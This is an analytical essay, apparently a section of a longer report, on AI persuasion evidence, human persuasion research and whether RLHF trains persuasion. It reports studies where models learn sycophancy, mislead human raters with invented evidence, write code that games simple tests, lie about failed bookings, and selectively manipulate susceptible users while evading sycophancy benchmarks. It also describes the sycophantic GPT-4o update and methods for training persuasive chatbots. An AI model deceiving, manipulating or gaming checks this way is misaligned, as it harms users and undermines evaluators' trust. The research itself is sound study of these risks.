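Tadepalli looked for effects of AI persuasion after the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none, though we might expect some if AI can beat champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what he would expect if late AI messages had won over voters for the Republicans.

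This is weak evidence about conversational persuasion, because the experiments found AI's advantage in live conversation and these were advertisements. The national result also has the same problem as a simple comparison of the places Hitler visited with the rest of Germany. The Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

The campaigns that used chatbots to text with voters are a closer test. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more, so very few people were willing to talk for much longer than the laboratory's 14 minutes.

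The low response rate is enough to explain why nobody saw an effect. If the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by 13 points, as it did in the laboratory, the average shift across all the voters it targeted would have been 1.7% × 13, or about 0.2 points. A human expert with the same response rate would have produced a shift of about 0.1 points. Nobody could detect such a small difference in an election result, so the midterms don't show whether the chatbot is superhuman in conversation.

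Attention can matter more than skill. If a friend's message got replies from 40% of people and moved those who replied by only 5 points, the average shift would be 2 points, about nine times the chatbot's. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, considers attention the main bottleneck. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could then persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The saving is useful, but far smaller than the near-zero cost of chatbot text might suggest.

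Tadepalli also points to covert propaganda. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations used older models and mostly posted messages to strangers, so they too failed mainly because they didn't get an audience.

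Tadepalli calls the laboratory setting "easy-mode persuasion". Participants sign up for a conversation and read long messages, and he thinks their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. A canvasser on a doorstep first has to get a stranger to stop and listen. Much of a canvasser's skill may lie in doing that, which could explain why professional canvassers who had held thousands of conversations did no better than amateurs who had won a tournament when both argued about policy in typed conversations.

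Hackenburg and colleagues accept some of these objections and have good replies to others. They acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey, and that their results may not extend to speech or to persuaders whom the listener already knows. But they doubt that the text format alone explains why the humans lost. They cite studies showing that video political messages were only slightly more persuasive than text, and that attentive, non-judgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. AI's lead also held in listeners' first session, so it didn't depend on people who kept coming back.

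Their strongest reply is that hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, including about politics. A campaign has to approach strangers to find an audience, whereas users already come to the company that runs a popular assistant. The failure of campaign chatbots is therefore weak evidence of what such a company could do if it chose to favour one side.

The listeners in these contests weren't told that they were talking to an AI. Knowing might also make people resist, but the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) point the other way. Participants talked with an AI about questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and some believed it was another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see no point in trying to change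 it. However, few people care deeply about when to exercise, and they may argue harder with an AI about abortion or immigration.

Linch places present systems between the median human and the median professional, mainly because of the lack of visible effects in the world. But Linch also sees signs that laboratory tests can understate what a model can do. When OpenAI had raters compare GPT-4o's written arguments with those on r/ChangeMyView, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile, well below the 98th percentile reached in the later covert experiment on the forum itself. The covert accounts' false identities may explain some of that gap, though. The forum's users, like the paid participants, had also already agreed to listen.

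Linch's estimate is reasonable for the whole job of a professional persuader, which includes finding an audience and earning its trust. It is too low for typed conversations with people who have agreed to take part, because in large experiments of that kind AI beat every group of professionals it faced. A campaign could compare AI and human canvassers on the whole job by assigning voters to one or the other at random and measuring the effect on everyone it tried to contact, including the 98% who never reply.

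## Whether persuasiveness is one ability or many

If typed conversation and the full job of a professional persuader draw on different abilities, an AI can beat experts at the first and still trail the average professional at the second. Whether persuasion has a single ceiling also depends on how separate these abilities are. If persuasiveness is one ability, one score can rank every persuader, and a limit found in one task is evidence about limits in the others. If it is many, an AI could be close to the limit in text debate but far from it in sales, negotiation or leadership, where people might still be ahead.

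Even if persuasiveness is a single ability, its limits would differ between tasks. The limit might be the listener's reading time in one task and a lack of trust in another.

### How much persuaders and listeners differ

The group averages in the 2026 contests could have hidden a few people who were as persuasive as AI. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated each human persuader's effect separately, with two estimates for each debater who returned after coaching. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with AI's average of 13.9.

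These estimates come from a method that pulls each person's result towards their group's average, because most people held too few conversations for a precise measurement; the ordinary survey workers averaged about eight each. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 results were significantly higher than AI's. If everyone had been exactly as good as AI, chance would have produced about 16.

Persuaders within a group differed very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If the 1,154 tournament entrants varied by that much, a tournament that ranked them perfectly would have picked 87 people who were, on average, about 1.3 points better than the average entrant. The winners did 2.5 points better than the ordinary survey workers, so part of the difference may come from their higher pay and extra practice rather than talent.

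AI's lead was also significant on all 10 policy issues, where it ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of 49 subgroups of listeners. It was larger among listeners who initially opposed the position, partly because those who already agreed had less room to move.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that different groups respond to the same message in much the same way. If a message moves Democrats from 70 to 75 on an agreement scale, it will tend to move Republicans from, say, 30 to 35. The groups still disagree as much as before, but the message that works best on one will usually work best on the other. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* (2024) reports eight experiments in which persuaders did not reliably do better with listeners who resembled them, which is consistent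 with Coppock's argument.

Democrats and Republicans can shift in the same direction and by similar amounts even if individuals differ greatly in how easily they are persuaded, because the easily moved listeners Moore and colleagues found could be equally common in both parties.

This evidence suggests that skill in typed policy debate carries over from one issue or audience to another. It is much weaker evidence about other tasks. Seventeen of the canvassers took part in both the opinion contest and the fundraising one, so comparing each person's two results would test directly whether skill carries over between those tasks. But the result would be very noisy, because 17 people is a small sample and these persuaders differed little from one another.

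### Arguments that work on one issue and fail on another

If persuasion depended on a few general techniques, the same types of argument should be the most persuasive on most issues. *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2022) tested this with 336 short arguments. Each of 14 types of argument, such as appeals to experts, metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives, was used to argue for and against 12 British policies. More than 3,300 people saw pairs of arguments on the same policy and chose the more persuasive one.

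From these choices they estimated a strength for every argument, which they split into three parts:

strength = advantage of that side of the issue + average for that type of argument + remainder specific to the argument

Appeals to experts did best on average, and personal attacks and metaphors did worst. But the part of each argument's effect that its type didn't explain varied much more than the averages for the types. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for nationalising the railways and among the weakest for extending surveillance powers. Appeals to national greatness worked fairly well against fracking and badly against expanding Heathrow airport.

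People's opinions about which argument is persuasive can be wrong, so Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment on different people. The ratings from the first experiment strongly predicted which arguments changed the new participants' attitudes, and by how much. The researchers had adapted many of the arguments from speeches in Parliament and written the rest themselves. Their own arguments did about as well as the politicians', which suggests that professional experience counts for little in short written arguments.

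In *What's at stake in political messaging?* (2022), Luke Hewitt reached similar conclusions from a large set of online experiments. He found that one message could be many times as effective as another written for the same purpose. None of the theories he tested reliably predicted which messages would be strong, and tailoring messages to particular groups had mixed results across issues.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns, mostly Democratic, had commissioned to test their own advertisements in 2018 and 2020. The effects of the 617 advertisements typically differed from the average by about 50%. The researchers then checked whether features that academics or campaigners consider important, such as a negative tone or new facts about a candidate, predicted which advertisements did better. Features that predicted success in one set of elections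 mostly didn't in the next. Only one of 39 comparisons gave a consistent result. In the 2020 races, pushier advertisements made candidates better liked, though they didn't consistently win more votes.

Testing advertisements was more useful than relying on theory. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again. In their simulations, a typical Senate campaign would gain the most votes by spending 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing. A persuader could therefore do well on many issues without a technique that works on all of them, provided it can find out what works on each.

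The best approach may also depend on the format. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 400 people wrote arguments about immigration, climate and transgender rights for readers who disagreed with them. About 30% of the attempts moved the reader towards the writer's side and 11% moved the reader away. The most successful writers told personal stories and acknowledged the reader's point of view. Overloading readers with facts was ineffective.

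Hackenburg and colleagues got a different result from the 2026 contests. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Both results could be right, because one short message about a divisive issue differs from a long exchange about policies that debaters chose because they were easy to argue. People in both experiments also chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the difference.

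Some of a persuader's influence comes from who they are. In *Can Leaders Persuade?*, participants heard speeches about immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, or an actor's recordings of the same speeches. Both the words and the speaker mattered, and the presidents could persuade people by saying something listeners hadn't expected from them. An AI could match Trump's speechwriters at writing a speech in favour of immigration, but it couldn't reproduce the surprise of hearing Trump give it.

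### Changing opinions and getting people to act

People can be convinced of something and still not act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the methods that change opinions also get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address.

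The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

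With so few combinations, these correlations are very imprecise, and the true values could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The evidence on how the AI persuaded people is stronger. In the first experiment, the versions of the AI that people said they had learned more from also changed their support for the petition more (a correlation of 0.87). The correlation for signing the petition was −0.15. Both correlations were almost the same in the second experiment.

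The strategies in the second experiment show the same split:

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| All the strategies combined, with the AI choosing among them | 23.7 points |
| Helping people plan when and how they will act | 21.2 |
| Asking for a small commitment, then a larger one | 20.6 |
| Giving information about the issue | 16.2 |

Information was the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it was still about four fifths as effective as the average strategy at getting them. An AI that had learned only to change opinions would still get many people to act, but it would do better with another method.

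The two tasks also involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Those supporters had little left to learn but hadn't yet acted. Similarly, if a homeowner already agrees that the roof needs repair, a roofer might do more by offering an appointment on Tuesday than by taking another damp reading.

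These results complicate the finding that AI beat professional canvassers at fundraising. For that contest, Hackenburg and colleagues replaced the AI's usual instructions and told it to explain what each donation would achieve, because that had worked in the petition research. AI therefore won at two kinds of task, but the researchers chose the method for each. The combined strategy for petitions did at least as well as any single method, which suggests that AI can choose a method fairly well by itself.

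### How many tasks a general claim needs

Two persuaders can swap places when the task changes. Suppose that Ana and Ben both sell roofs, and that each wins over these shares of unconvinced homeowners:

| Task | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Typed conversation | 40% | 30% |
| Visit in person | 20% | 28% |

If half of the firm's customers prefer to type, Ana persuades 30% of all customers and Ben persuades 29%. If only 40% prefer to type, she persuades 28% and he persuades 28.8%. Ana does better than Ben only when typed conversations make up more than about 44% of the work, so which of them is more persuasive in general depends on how much each task counts.

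With many tasks, we can treat persuaders as Blumenau and Lauderdale treated arguments, and split an AI's lead over people into two parts:

lead in a task = average lead over all tasks + part specific to that task

Let g be the average lead and s the standard deviation of the task-specific part. For a tester to have an 80% chance of showing that the average lead is real, the number of randomly chosen tasks must be at least roughly:

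n = (2.8 × s / g)²

The tester needs a few more when n is small, because the spread between tasks is then also uncertain. For an average lead of 6 points, and assuming that the task-specific parts follow a bell curve and the tester measures each task exactly:

| Spread of the lead between tasks | Share of tasks in which AI leads | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 99.9% | 4 |
| 6 points | 84% | 10 |
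| 12 points | 69% | 34 |
| 24 points | 60% | 128 |

The ten policy issues in the 2026 contests resemble the top row, since their range of 3.0 to 9.6 points implies a spread of about 2. Nobody knows the spread across tasks as different as debating, selling and negotiating. In the lower rows, AI is more persuasive on average but still loses to people in about a third or more of tasks.

Testing more issues can't replace testing more kinds of task when the aim is to estimate AI's general lead in persuasion. Suppose that lead has a standard deviation of 6 points between kinds of task and 2 points between issues within each kind. An average over ten issues in typed debate would then estimate the general lead with a standard error of about 6 points, hardly better than a single issue. Testing one issue in each of ten kinds of task would reduce the standard error to 2 points.

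Druckman's framework suggests how many kinds of persuasion there are. It covers speakers, receivers, topics, content, media, five features of the setting (such as competition and culture) and four outcomes (attitudes, behaviour, emotions and identity). With only two options for each of the first ten features, there are 2¹⁰ × 4, or 4,096, combinations. A tester wouldn't need to try them all. The number of tasks needed depends on how much results vary between combinations, and 34 chosen at random could be enough. Comparing the results is harder, because points on an opinion scale, pounds donated and signed contracts have no common unit. Recording only who won each task would avoid this problem, but would leave out the size of each win.

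AI beat human experts in both kinds of task tested, changing opinions on policy and raising small donations. If AI and experts were equally likely to win at each new kind of task, AI would win the first two a quarter of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

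## Whether training on human approval brings persuasion first

The AI models that beat expert persuaders in 2026 were general-purpose products instructed to supply information. One possible source of their skill is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People compare a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Correct answers can raise the score, but so can wrong answers that seem correct. If RLHF builds persuasive skill in this way, developers are training persuaders unintentionally, and we should expect persuasion to arrive early.

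### How training magnifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training makes a chatbot more *sycophantic*, or more inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. Suppose the owner of a sound roof tells a chatbot that it is failing. Before training, the chatbot agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the homeowner in the rest. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, the usual statistical model of preferences gives agreement a higher reward by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement:

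odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap)

Here β is how hard the developer trains for reward. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, the results are:

| Training strength, β | Chatbot agrees, if 60% of ratings favour agreement | Chatbot agrees, if 40% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

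A slight preference among raters can therefore become a nearly fixed habit in the chatbot, whether good or bad. If the chatbot never agrees with the mistake to begin with, training has no agreement to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often preferences favour sycophancy over the truth. They took questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and for each one used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates, the chatbot agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

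Sycophancy is different from persuasion. A chatbot that tells a doubtful homeowner to trust their instincts may get a good rating without moving their estimate from 30%. To raise it to 50%, the chatbot has to contradict the homeowner, who may resent it. Training on approval can therefore make a chatbot less willing to change minds. It rewards persuasion only when a good rating depends on changing what the rater believes or does.

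### Convincing people that wrong answers are right

When a rater has to judge whether an answer is correct, the rating depends on what the rater believes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models. The first read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either of two reward models, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. The second wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each program.

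Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and 10 students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
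|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The second wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried on them.

The experiment had serious flaws, according to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passages. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to be right, so it can raise its reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question-answering set-ups with the full text, a newer model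 and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

They didn't repeat the human part of the study. When they cut the passages again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the cuts alone can't explain it. The programming result also looks more reliable. The code cut short about a third of those problems, but in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect. Wen's team replied there that many companies shorten texts to save computing power, and that raters in a hurry can't check long passages either.

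The question-answering results are therefore good evidence about training when a model can't find the right answer, but not when finding it would bring more reward. Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond those two tasks. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but in a test about marketplace products it also increased unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These measures describe what the model wrote and don't show how many people believed it.

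### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot can also earn a better rating by changing what the user does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. (Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen and colleagues, and he accepts that training on users' ratings can reward manipulation.)

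In two of the four settings, the model only had to please users. Those who wanted to take drugs or held strong political opinions rated a chatbot higher when it agreed with them, so the model learned to agree.

In the other two settings, the model learned to steer people. In one, a booking tool failed without users seeing it. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When Williams and colleagues had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but steered more users away from booking. In the last setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation made them enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users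 went ahead.

Most real users wouldn't reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues also tried a version in which only 2% of the users seeking therapy did. If users rate the chatbot only on whether it suits them, being honest with everyone pleases 98% of them, but encouraging only the susceptible ones pleases them all. The model learned to recognise susceptible users from what they had written, and it encouraged them while treating the others properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

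The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, and often described the susceptible ones as gullible, so the results don't show how well the method would work on real people. Training on longer conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce much more harm. The experiment does show that a model can learn to selectively manipulate susceptible users from ratings alone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

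On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o trained with rewards that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

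The episode is the strongest evidence that training on real users' approval can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic. It fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, as ChatGPT users do. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it published no measurement of whether the update changed anyone's beliefs, so the episode is only weak evidence about persuasion.

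Ten days before the release was complete, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its tests for severe dangers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserved those categories for risks that meet five criteria, including that they are measurable, severe, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse.

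A persuasion test might have missed OpenAI's sycophantic update, because a chatbot can flatter people without changing their minds. Rules for customers don't solve the problem of sycophancy either, since it came from the company's own training. The contests of 2026 showed that researchers can measure at least the short-term effects of persuasion.

### Training a model to change minds

Developers can reward persuasion directly. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would move the listener. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. They also trained some models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The gains compare as follows with those from instructions and from size:

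| Change | Added shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model, open models | 2.3 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model, leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |

Training for persuasion therefore helped about as much as one good instruction. It helped a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, the most, raising its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without the money for a leading model could have trained a small one to be equally persuasive.

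That small model's first 6 points are evidence against approval training as the main source of persuasive skill. Hackenburg and colleagues had trained it to chat by having it imitate ordinary conversations, without ratings, though some of those conversations may have come from a chatbot that was trained on ratings. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, which shows that a company's later training can matter more, but outsiders don't know which part of that training made the difference. The more persuasive version dates from March 2025, before the sycophantic update.

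The reward model also made the open models give about 1.2 more checkable claims per conversation. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so the added claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The reward model was probably also selecting for something besides the amount of information, such as the choice of facts.

These results come from fairly light training, in which the reward model selected among replies the chatbot could already write. Full training could teach the chatbot to write better ones. At nine minutes per conversation and $20 an hour, paying listeners for 56,283 conversations would cost about $170,000. The $100 million budget in *Risks from AI persuasion* would pay for more than 500 times as many.

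### Reasons to expect persuasion late

Language models learn from text what people tend to say, but they get little practice at trying a remark on a real person and seeing whether it changes their mind. Such practice is slow, and its results are noisy. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two chatbots is more persuasive, and the true difference is 1 point. If changes in people's views have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the developer needs about 7,600 conversations with each chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the same prices, the comparison would cost about $46,000. In mathematics, a program can check a numerical answer or a formal proof at almost no cost, so a model can practise on millions of problems.

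A large AI company can afford the conversations, and it already has many more for free. In some of these, users start undecided and end by writing that the chatbot has convinced them, which a developer could use as a reward. *Risks from AI persuasion* adds that a persuader needs to plan over only minutes or hours, and can start by imitating skilled people. Waiting is harder to avoid, because a developer who wants to reward changes of mind that last six months has to wait six months for each result. Rewarding immediate changes instead may produce a persuader whose effect soon fades.

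The evolutionary argument applies to persuaders as well as listeners. People who could win allies and partners tended to have more descendants, but proving theorems gave hardly anyone that advantage. Human persuaders should therefore be much closer to the best possible performance than human mathematicians are, and AI should overtake the mathematicians first.

The 2026 contests partly support this argument. Coached debaters matched an AI that had to write at their speed and length, as we would expect if evolution had left little room for better technique. But humans couldn't evolve a chatbot's writing speed, and listeners didn't evolve to deal with speakers who have it, so the argument applies poorly to persuaders that win by supplying more information.

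### The order in which abilities arrived

Some people who accepted the evolutionary argument expected superhuman mathematics long before superhuman persuasion, the opposite of what Altman's October 2023 post suggests. *Risks from AI persuasion* also put low odds on persuasion coming early. It gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. It gave a 30% chance each that an AI companion or assistant with influence like that of a partner or trusted adviser would be possible that early.

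QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports the mathematical results below, which come from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a problem set run by the research group Epoch AI. The cybersecurity levels are OpenAI's own judgements of danger, from its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* and *Path to Astra* (both 2026).

| Date | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mathematics | The best AI model solves about 5% of the problems |
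| February 2026 | Cybersecurity | OpenAI treats a new model as "High" risk for the first time, as a precaution |
| June 2026 | Persuasion | Researchers report that AI beats expert persuaders in conversation |
| September 2026 | Cybersecurity | OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level |
| September 2026 | Mathematics | GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on a corrected version of the problem set |

Only the persuasion result comes from a direct contest with human experts, so the table can't show exactly when AI overtook people in each field. The dates also depend on when someone ran a test. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved its listeners by 11.8 points in the earlier experiments, while elite debaters moved theirs by 8.3 points in the later ones. AI may therefore have been able to beat the debaters a year before anyone reported it, although the issues and listeners differed between the experiments.

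If Altman meant only that AI would become more persuasive than people before it surpassed them at everything, his prediction has held so far for typed conversations about policy and requests for small donations. *Risks from AI persuasion* predicted that such success would come mostly from standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and pretending to belong to the listener's group. In the experiments, it came mostly from information, which models can acquire without any training on approval.

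The prediction has not held if it meant that persuasion would arrive while AI was still weak in other difficult fields. Major advances in mathematics and hacking came within months of the persuasion result, so defenders didn't get a long period when persuasion was the only advanced ability to worry about.

Nobody can yet test whether persuasion came "well before" general superhuman intelligence, as Altman predicted, because that depends on when general superhuman intelligence arrives. The lead will have been a year or two if it arrives in 2027, but if it takes until the 2040s, Altman will have been right by a wide margin, even though AI became good at mathematics at about the same time as it became persuasive.
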